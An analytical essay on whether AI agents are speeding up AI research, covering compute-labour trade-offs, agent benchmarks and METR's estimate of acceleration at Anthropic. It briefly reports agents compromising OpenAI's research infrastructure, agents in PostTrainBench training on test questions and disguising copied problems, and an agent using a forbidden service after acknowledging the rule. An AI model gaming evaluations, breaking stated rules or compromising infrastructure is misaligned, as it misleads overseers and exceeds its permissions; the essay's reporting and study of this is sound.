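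Both sides can cite the rule for dividing compute between model size and data as evidence. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models, with little extra data. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow together. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of his test models, which is what the sceptics would predict.

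It also traced the mistake to two choices unrelated to a shortage of chips. Kaplan's team had left some of each model's internal numbers out of the count and had used the same initial rise in the learning rate for models of every size. More careful researchers could have found both problems in the small experiments that OpenAI had already run, which supports Davidson's argument.

The Transformer is a milder case of the same thing. A small test today shows a large advantage over an LSTM, so a good researcher would know that it was worth testing on more chips. But the small test would still understate the Transformer's value by a large factor.

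An elasticity of zero would mean that better judgement saves no compute at all, which I find hard to believe. The claim that better judgement could keep replacing compute without limit is much stronger, and so far nobody has evidence for it.

### Evidence from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's accounts of its own research in 2026 contain more direct evidence. The November account describes a survey in which OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 people answered.

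These are large sacrifices, which suggests that staff find the agents very useful. But nobody had to make the sacrifice, and three months is too short to feel the full loss of a colleague.

Staff would part with a smaller share of their compute than of their colleagues, but this doesn't show that compute is scarcer than people. Agents do the work of people, so a team that keeps its agents can more easily spare a colleague than a chip. We also can't determine σ from the answers. If agents simply multiply the work each person gets done, a team that has lost 40% of its people breaks even when the multiplier is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. With that multiplier, the answer about compute fits σ = 0.5 if the weight of compute is 0.48, σ = 1 if it is 0.59, and σ = 2 if it is 0.64. Nobody knows the weight precisely enough to tell which σ is right.

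The other piece of evidence is how OpenAI reallocated its chips. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted where GPT-6 Astra could run because of early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in its reinforcement learning work fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models were already using about three times as many chips as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

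So researchers had other uses ready for the chips within days. This suggests that the company had more experiments waiting than it could run, since a company short of things to try would have left more of the chips idle. It is little evidence of how good the replacement experiments were, because OpenAI pays for its chips whether or not it uses them, and even a mediocre experiment is better than none. And because researchers replaced one use of compute with another, the episode can't show whether labour could have replaced compute.

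A less noticed episode from the same summer points to engineering. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which keeps each program in its own enclosed environment. It soon restored the service with tighter restrictions. The amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows to fit. For that period, the company had the chips and lacked working software to use them. (It had also paused some training deliberately, so the software can't account for the whole fall.)

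Engineering still takes time on ordinary days. TechRadar reports that agents have cut some work on testing experimental tools from several days to one, but adds that more research activity does not by itself show that progress is faster.

As agents do more of the labour, labour and compute become harder to separate, because agents run on chips. A chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The effect on experiments depends on how large that share is, which no company has published. If OpenAI's share started at 0.01%, for example, it would still be only 1%.

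### Are good ideas scarce?

A laboratory with plenty of engineers and chips could still make slow progress if it had no good ideas to try. It could also have good ideas but too few chips to test them. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said that forming a hypothesis was quick, which suggests that laboratories have more good ideas than they have the chips to test.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research and said such research received most of the company's compute.

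Refusals alone don't show that good ideas are going to waste. Any organisation with a budget turns proposals down, and a company that wants a better chatbot might refuse a video project even if it had ten times as many chips. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the rejected ideas would have worked.

Ideas also differ greatly in value. Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual changes were worth less than a factor of 2, while the Transformer was worth a factor of hundreds. Small ideas seem to be plentiful and large ones rare. A laboratory can therefore have more small ideas than its chips can test and still lack large ones.

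When computing power is scarce, research taste, the ability to pick out promising ideas, helps more than a larger supply of ideas. If a laboratory has enough computing power for five large tests a month and one idea in ten works, it will find one success every two months on average. An agent that suggests a thousand more ideas of the same quality only makes the queue longer. An agent that picks better candidates, so that three in ten of the tested ideas work, triples the rate of success with the same chips. Research taste can therefore replace computing power, but only up to a point. With perfect judgement all five tests would succeed, ten times the original rate, and any further gain would have to come from more tests or more valuable ideas.

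Good ideas may also become harder to find as researchers use them up. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. If the share of ideas that work fell from one in ten to one in twenty, the laboratory would need twice as many tests to maintain its pace.

Some kinds of improvement also have a fixed limit. If training software already gets half of the possible work out of a chip, even the best engineer can only double its speed. Agents seem most likely to find fast, easily checked improvements of this sort first, so an early burst of progress could slow down once they have found them. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude without reaching an obvious limit, and nobody can say in advance which of the remaining ideas could bring similar gains.

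## How well do agents do AI research?

By 2026, coding agents could speed up a small training program far more than a skilled person could in a working day. But when researchers gave one of the strongest models six days to answer each of two open research questions, experts rejected both of its papers. Results on many other tests fell between these two, and agents generally did better when a program could score their work.

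### Engineering against the clock

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, compared agents with human experts on seven problems in AI research engineering. One problem was to speed up a training program, and another was to use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. A program scored each solution. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents of 2024 wrote and tested solutions much faster than people did but gained less from extra time. *PaperBench* (2025) found a similar pattern when OpenAI's o1 and eight people who had or were pursuing machine-learning PhDs tried to reproduce published AI research. The model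 led at first, but the people overtook it after 24 hours.

Anthropic's training-code task, described earlier, shows how much engineering skill has grown since then. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

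These figures don't mean that the model is thirteen times as good as a researcher. Speedups multiply, so fixing three separate inefficiencies worth factors of 4, 4 and 3.25 makes a program 52 times as fast. Anthropic doesn't say how far a person would get in a week. A company's real training code also has much less waste to remove, because engineers have already spent years on it.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

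The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Contestants can change almost anything about the training program, so the task is more open-ended than those in RE-Bench, but they learn within minutes whether a change helped. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time on eight GPUs from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

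Agents were poor at AI research until recently. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce earlier speedrun records even with detailed hints. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search reduced the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, compared with 2.1 minutes for the best human entry.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports a much larger test, with 153 runs by 18 models. The test used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants mainly change the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its internal numbers. Each agent had eight GPUs and no internet access. It started with a program that needed 3,290 steps, and it had information that a better method existed but not what the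 method was. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps, though the contest's organisers had not yet accepted it.

To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starting points. The average loss had to be slightly below the target, by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. The table, based on Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, gives the best run for each of six of the models.

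| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap to the human claim closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

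Small differences in the table mean little. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the 35 steps between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Fable 5's much larger final lead came from a run three times as long. Prime Intellect also started several runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so the table shows how each model does on a good run. The gap between the Claude models at the top and GPT-5.5 is too large to be noise.

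Prime Intellect found that the models mostly had the same ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models abandoned a family of ideas after one failed test, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but improved it together.

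Better tools for this kind of work made less difference than a better model. In *Prime Agent* (2026), one model ran about six times as many small side experiments per training run when its harness made them easier to run, but the choice of harness had little effect on the final records compared with the noise.

### New ideas and old ones

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes all resembled ones already in the research literature.

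In an earlier experiment, agents gained a lot from other people's ideas. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks with access to everything that human contestants had posted. Claude reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both beating the human record at the time of 2,990. Claude's best recipe depended on a method from a contestant's public submission. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on its starting point.

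GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 steps in August without the internet. That run lasted about a day, while the May agents had two weeks and around 100 human interventions, so internet access can't explain the whole difference. But the novelty test also suggests that these agents were good at combining and tuning known methods and poor at inventing ones that worked.

Human contestants also relied mostly on known methods. METR sorted the 77 records by where their techniques came from and found that those taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted techniques contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. An agent without new ideas could therefore have achieved most of the speedup, provided someone else had published the techniques.

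The inventions mattered more outside the contest, where one of them, an optimizer called Muon, later helped train large models such as Kimi K2. The four records credited partly to AI agents were much more modest, though METR notes that they looked like typical recent human entries. One of the four agents noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug people had missed for months.

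AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best evidence that automated search can find something new. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method DeepMind knew of, which was based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969. AlphaEvolve also made an important part of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%.

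The matrix result was new, but finding it took a search through a vast number of candidates, each of which a computer could check exactly. The method doesn't help a researcher who has no quick way to tell a good candidate from a bad one. Under tighter time limits, most agents can sometimes find a clever trick, but none does so reliably. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), agents had 40 to 120 minutes for each of seven machine-learning tasks. On five of the tasks, the winner won because of one non-obvious trick that no other agent found, and each of the five had a different winner.

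### Turning a raw model into a useful one

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training. They gave each agent a small model that had not yet been post-trained, a benchmark on which to improve the model's score, ten hours on one GPU and no starting code. They repeated this for four models and seven benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

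| Model tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5% |
| Untrained model, shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2% |
| Trained by the company that released it | 51.1% |

The agent's result looks much less impressive next to the second row. Untrained models often give the right answer in the wrong format, and a few examples fix much of this. In ten hours, the best agent gained only about five points more than the examples did. But agents had improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before the study, scored 9.9%.

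Agents beat the companies on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to 89% on a test of function calling, which means writing correctly formatted requests to other software. Google's version scored 67%, but Google had trained it for general use, while the agent optimized only for this test.

That agent had also often trained on the function-calling test's own questions, which were in a file misleadingly labelled "train". Rank and colleagues used another language model to look for cheating. When it flagged a run, they replaced that run's score with the untrained model's, so the 89% is only as reliable as that detector. Opus 4.6 was the best agent and also the one flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions in them.

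Most agents used the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and only some of the time. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that later systems improved their PostTrainBench results by giving agents more structure, such as a shared record of the datasets they had tried. People designed that structure, so some of the improvement came from human judgement.

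In another experiment, described in *Athanor* (2026), a team of four agents did as well as the company that released the model. The agents reached a score of 49.7 with fine-tuning, then 61.7 with reinforcement learning. They raised the score to 65.5 by averaging the internal numbers of models that different agents had trained, and to 66.1 with a final round in which models learned from their own outputs. Each method was already known, but the agents chose the order and wrote the programs that combined them.

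Comparisons with people also depend on how much work the people have done. The automated search that reached a time of 19.7 minutes on the speedrun scored 69.4% on a post-training task, slightly above the best human expert's 68.8%. It did worse against people on the speedrun, where it was competing with work that dozens of them had built up over more than a year.

### How Sol trained Luna

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as part of actual product development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher used a loosely specified prompt to ask Sol to find the right training settings, choose suitable GPUs, start the training program and check that everything was running correctly.

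Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, said most of the settings came from Sol's own post-training, so Sol only had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job. He thought this would otherwise have taken two senior researchers perhaps two more weeks.

That is a substantial saving, but mostly of engineering time. People had decided what Luna should learn, collected the training data and designed the method. OpenAI has not published how many earlier attempts failed, or how a version of Luna trained by people would have compared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

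### Two research questions, six days each

Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues wanted to test agents on whole research projects that no program could score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they used questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

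For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS. It had six days, a $3,000 budget for calls to the model, separate credits for GPUs and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. The personas paper scored 2, a rejection, and the other scored 1, a strong rejection.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPUs that kept crashing. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in their harness. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers were impressed by the agents' surveys of earlier work and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own initial ones.

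The agents then gave up on those hypotheses too easily. The agent working on the question about tables tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for another approach, it wrote a paper arguing that none would work. The human expert, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

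A copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, also reviewed the agents' work. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims but did not redesign the weak experiments. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

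Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, in case the first harness had caused the earlier mistakes. This agent found a better dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little money to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions themselves, so they may have been harder on a different approach. Some of the researchers who ran the study are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The original authors had also spent months on their papers rather than six days.

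These problems make the exact scores unreliable, but they probably don't explain the rejections. The most serious criticisms were that data was hand-picked and that conclusions didn't follow from the experiments. The AI reviewer also made these criticisms, though it had no rival paper to defend. How far the result applies to newer models is less clear. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 fairly because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

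### The paper that passed peer review

An AI-written paper passed peer review in 2025. The Japanese company Sakana AI built a system called the AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. Sakana submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading conference. One received scores above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

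The 2025 and 2026 results came from different kinds of review, so they don't show that AI research got worse. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences do, and their reviewers usually spend a few hours on a paper, whereas the experts in the later study had worked on the same question for months. Submitting several papers also raises the chance of getting one accepted. If a mediocre paper has a 40% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of three gets in is 78%.

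Chance plays a large part in peer review, even at the main conferences. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The AI Scientist's one acceptance out of three submissions shows that it could write a paper that looked reasonable to reviewers, but is much weaker evidence that it could answer a hard question.

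### Length, scores or judgement?

Agents were good at speeding up code and weak at the two NeurIPS questions, but the two kinds of task differ in several ways. The NeurIPS questions took longer, had no automatic score and needed more judgement.

Task length alone is no longer a good explanation for agents' failures at research. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write training data for other models, one agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had three hours instead of 45 minutes. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) also found steady gains from extra time on machine-learning engineering. Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap on the speedrun in its first day and twice as much by the end of its run. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment made their worst decisions within hours, rather than after days of accumulated errors.

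Long tasks make agents more likely to forget instructions. The NeurIPS agents ignored rules they had acknowledged at the start. In PostTrainBench, one agent noted that it wasn't allowed to use an OpenAI service to generate training data, then used one about four and a half hours later. But better memory wouldn't have helped the NeurIPS agents judge which experiments were worth running.

The difference in feedback explains more. Feedback seems to be most useful when it is quick and responds to small improvements. On the speedrun, an agent can make a small change and soon see whether its score improved. The NeurIPS agents' AI reviewer kept rejecting their paper, but the rejections didn't show which of many possible changes would help.

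This also helps to explain why Anthropic reports a 76% success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks in May 2026. One such task was to fix a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude had to work out how to find the cause, but the fix was easy to confirm because the jobs stopped crashing. A researcher studying personas has no such clear sign that a question has been answered.

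Judgement matters even when there is a score. The weaker models on the speedrun rejected ideas after tests that were too weak to justify it, much as Opus 4.8 did on the NeurIPS questions. A score makes this mistake less harmful. Suppose an agent wrongly rejects half of all good ideas. If a training program has forty possible small improvements, the agent still finds twenty of them and makes a lot of progress, but if a research question has only one approach that works, the agent misses it half the time and makes no progress.

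If this is right, research ability should improve as models get better at interpreting experiments. The speedrun results suggest that newer models are better at this. Anthropic also tested models on 129 moments when its researchers took a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these figures don't show that the models have better judgement than its researchers. The rise from one model to the next is more informative, though it depends on Claude being a fair judge.

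A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Researchers could give agents the same question about tables and the same six days, but add a program that scores each proposed method on a hidden collection of real datasets. If agents then found a good method, the lack of a score was probably the main obstacle in the first experiment. If they still abandoned promising approaches after one weak test, the problem was their judgement.

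## Is AI-written code speeding up AI progress?

An agent that makes a small training program fifty times as fast may do little for a company's next model. AI companies have published many figures on how much code their agents write, but far fewer on whether their models improve faster as a result. Estimates of both exist for Anthropic:

| Quantity | Estimate for Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share of merged code that AI writes | Over 80% (May) |
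| Output per person | 8 times the lines of code (April to June), or 4 times the work by researchers' own estimate (March) |
| Speed of research | Perhaps 1.7 times, on one METR researcher's assumptions (July) |
| Speed at which models improve | About 1.9 times (October) |

The share of code written by AI is the least informative of these measures. A company where AI writes 80% of the code could be producing five times as much code as before, if people still write as much as they did, or the same amount, if people write a fifth as much.

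### What the laboratories count

The 80% is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low, because the tracing has gaps and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand.

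Google has said that AI writes 75% of its new code. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, in April 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a share similar to Anthropic's, but he included code that models had co-authored. That definition might count a file that a person wrote and an agent tidied, so the percentages can't show which company relies on AI most.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March it asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work people do only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic still thinks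 the true gain was somewhat lower.

Staff have since reported much larger gains. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in a May review, which found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the small sample and framing of a staff survey.

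Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads". In September it put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. But the easiest work to hand over probably went first, so the rest may take longer.

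Even an accurate figure for the share of work Claude does would not measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The actual gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

### From eight times the code to faster research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much researchers' total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model, if coding originally took up a share *c* of researchers' time and code output rises by a factor of *M*, total output rises by a factor of *M*^*c*. With *M* = 8 and *c* = 0.5, that factor is about 2.8.

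The estimated gain in total output barely changes with how well coding substitutes for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend the time they save on other things, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, Kwa gets a coding speedup of 23 times and a gain in total output of 2.75 times. If coding is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time on it, so a smaller speedup is enough. With an elasticity of 2, the coding speedup is 4.8 times and the total gain is 2.91 times.

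The quality of the extra code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and the total gain falls to roughly 2. Researchers may also write programs they hardly need because writing them has become easy or fun. Kwa allows for such problems and arrives at a central estimate of 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

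The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues suggests that even 2.5 may be too high. Developers in the study wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, which would mean 4.2 times the output under Kwa's simplest formula, but they released only 1.3 times as much software. The comparison is rough, since a laboratory can use an experiment without releasing anything. However, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

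AI research depends on chips as well as labour, so it speeds up by less than researchers' output does. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the speedup in research equals the gain in labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by the gain in computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, if researchers produce 2.5 times as much with the same chips, research goes about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling its speed would require them to produce 3.5 times as much.

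Anthropic has already run into other limits. People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Quick research may also fail to improve the final product. In one experiment, Anthropic had agents look for ways for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

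### Are the models improving faster?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. One point is a modest step, such as the improvement from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and on OpenAI's internal version of the index it has risen by 16.4 points a year. The technology writer Ramez Naam therefore argued in September 2026 that AI-written code had not yet accelerated AI progress.

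On 5 November, METR published evidence that AI progress had sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and had interviewed about 15 staff. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is less precise, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

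Much of the difference from the public trend comes from unreleased models. Three of those METR examined finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. METR also measured one company's models, while Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company, so a company that had been behind could speed up a great deal without changing the public trend.

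METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, mostly to assist human researchers. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved overall. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

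Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

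The report is still the best evidence available. METR had access to data that benchmark scores could not replace, and thezvi writes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Anthropic supplied the data, and no one has published a similar investigation of OpenAI or Google. Sarma and colleagues point out that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

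### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

Anthropic's test for a very large effect is a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the pace of its AI progress. In April 2026, the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that accompanied the model, put the company well short of this. In September, Anthropic still found no such doubling, although the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The Haiku 5.5 system card later gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because METR included newer unreleased models.

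METR's 1.9 is close to 2, but it includes the acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, which is a guess, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying the same 80% to the ends of METR's confidence interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, so Anthropic may or may not have passed its own test. The comparison is with a period when staff had already had Claude Code for some months, so the gain over having no AI would be somewhat larger.

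Whether a year counts as "sustained" depends on how Anthropic interprets its test. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

### When would the speedup feed itself?

A company that makes progress twice as fast with AI has not necessarily started a loop in which progress keeps getting faster. A simple model of such a loop is:

*A*′/*A* = *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

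*A* is the level of the software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power, and *A*′/*A* is its growth rate. *S* is research effort, and doubling it multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software that is twice as good provides twice the research effort. *S* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes *A*^(λ − β). Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β. The table shows how long each doubling of *A* takes if β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

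| Doubling | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 12 | 6.4 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 5.2 |

At λ = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before, so progress continues but slows, even when AI does all of its own research. At λ = 1.3, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the one before.

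Taken literally, the last column leads to infinitely good software in a little over five years, which can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth requires each pass through the loop to take less and less time, shrinking rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but the eighth doubling in the last column would take only 2.8 months. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

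METR's finding fits the first column as well as the last. If coding agents double a company's research effort once, and λ is 0.7, software immediately improves about 1.6 times as fast. That gain then fades as ideas get harder to find, unless effort keeps rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the more general point that progress can be fast without being self-sustaining, and that a feedback loop can become self-sustaining before anyone can see an acceleration. A single year of faster progress therefore can't show whether progress has become self-sustaining.

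### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In practice, AI doesn't do all the research, so research effort rises more slowly than the software improves. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by following one improvement all the way round it:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both roughly tripled each year. So a 1% increase in effort has produced about a 1% increase in efficiency, which corresponds to λ = β in the equation above.
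2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 4.5 points.
3. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again. This requires each point to add about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the last step, so they use the survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Going from no gain to a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, less than the required 15%. They consider even the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

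That conclusion is uncertain because it depends heavily on the first step. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year, not threefold. At that rate, each index point would need to add only about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. But if the real gain were 2.5 times, as Kwa estimates for Anthropic's researchers, each point would add about 6%, which would again be too little. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

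The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably growing. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If that were true of all the company's research, the loop would sustain itself as long as the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. Informal polls are weak evidence for such a remarkable conclusion, which is a good reason for companies to measure productivity properly.

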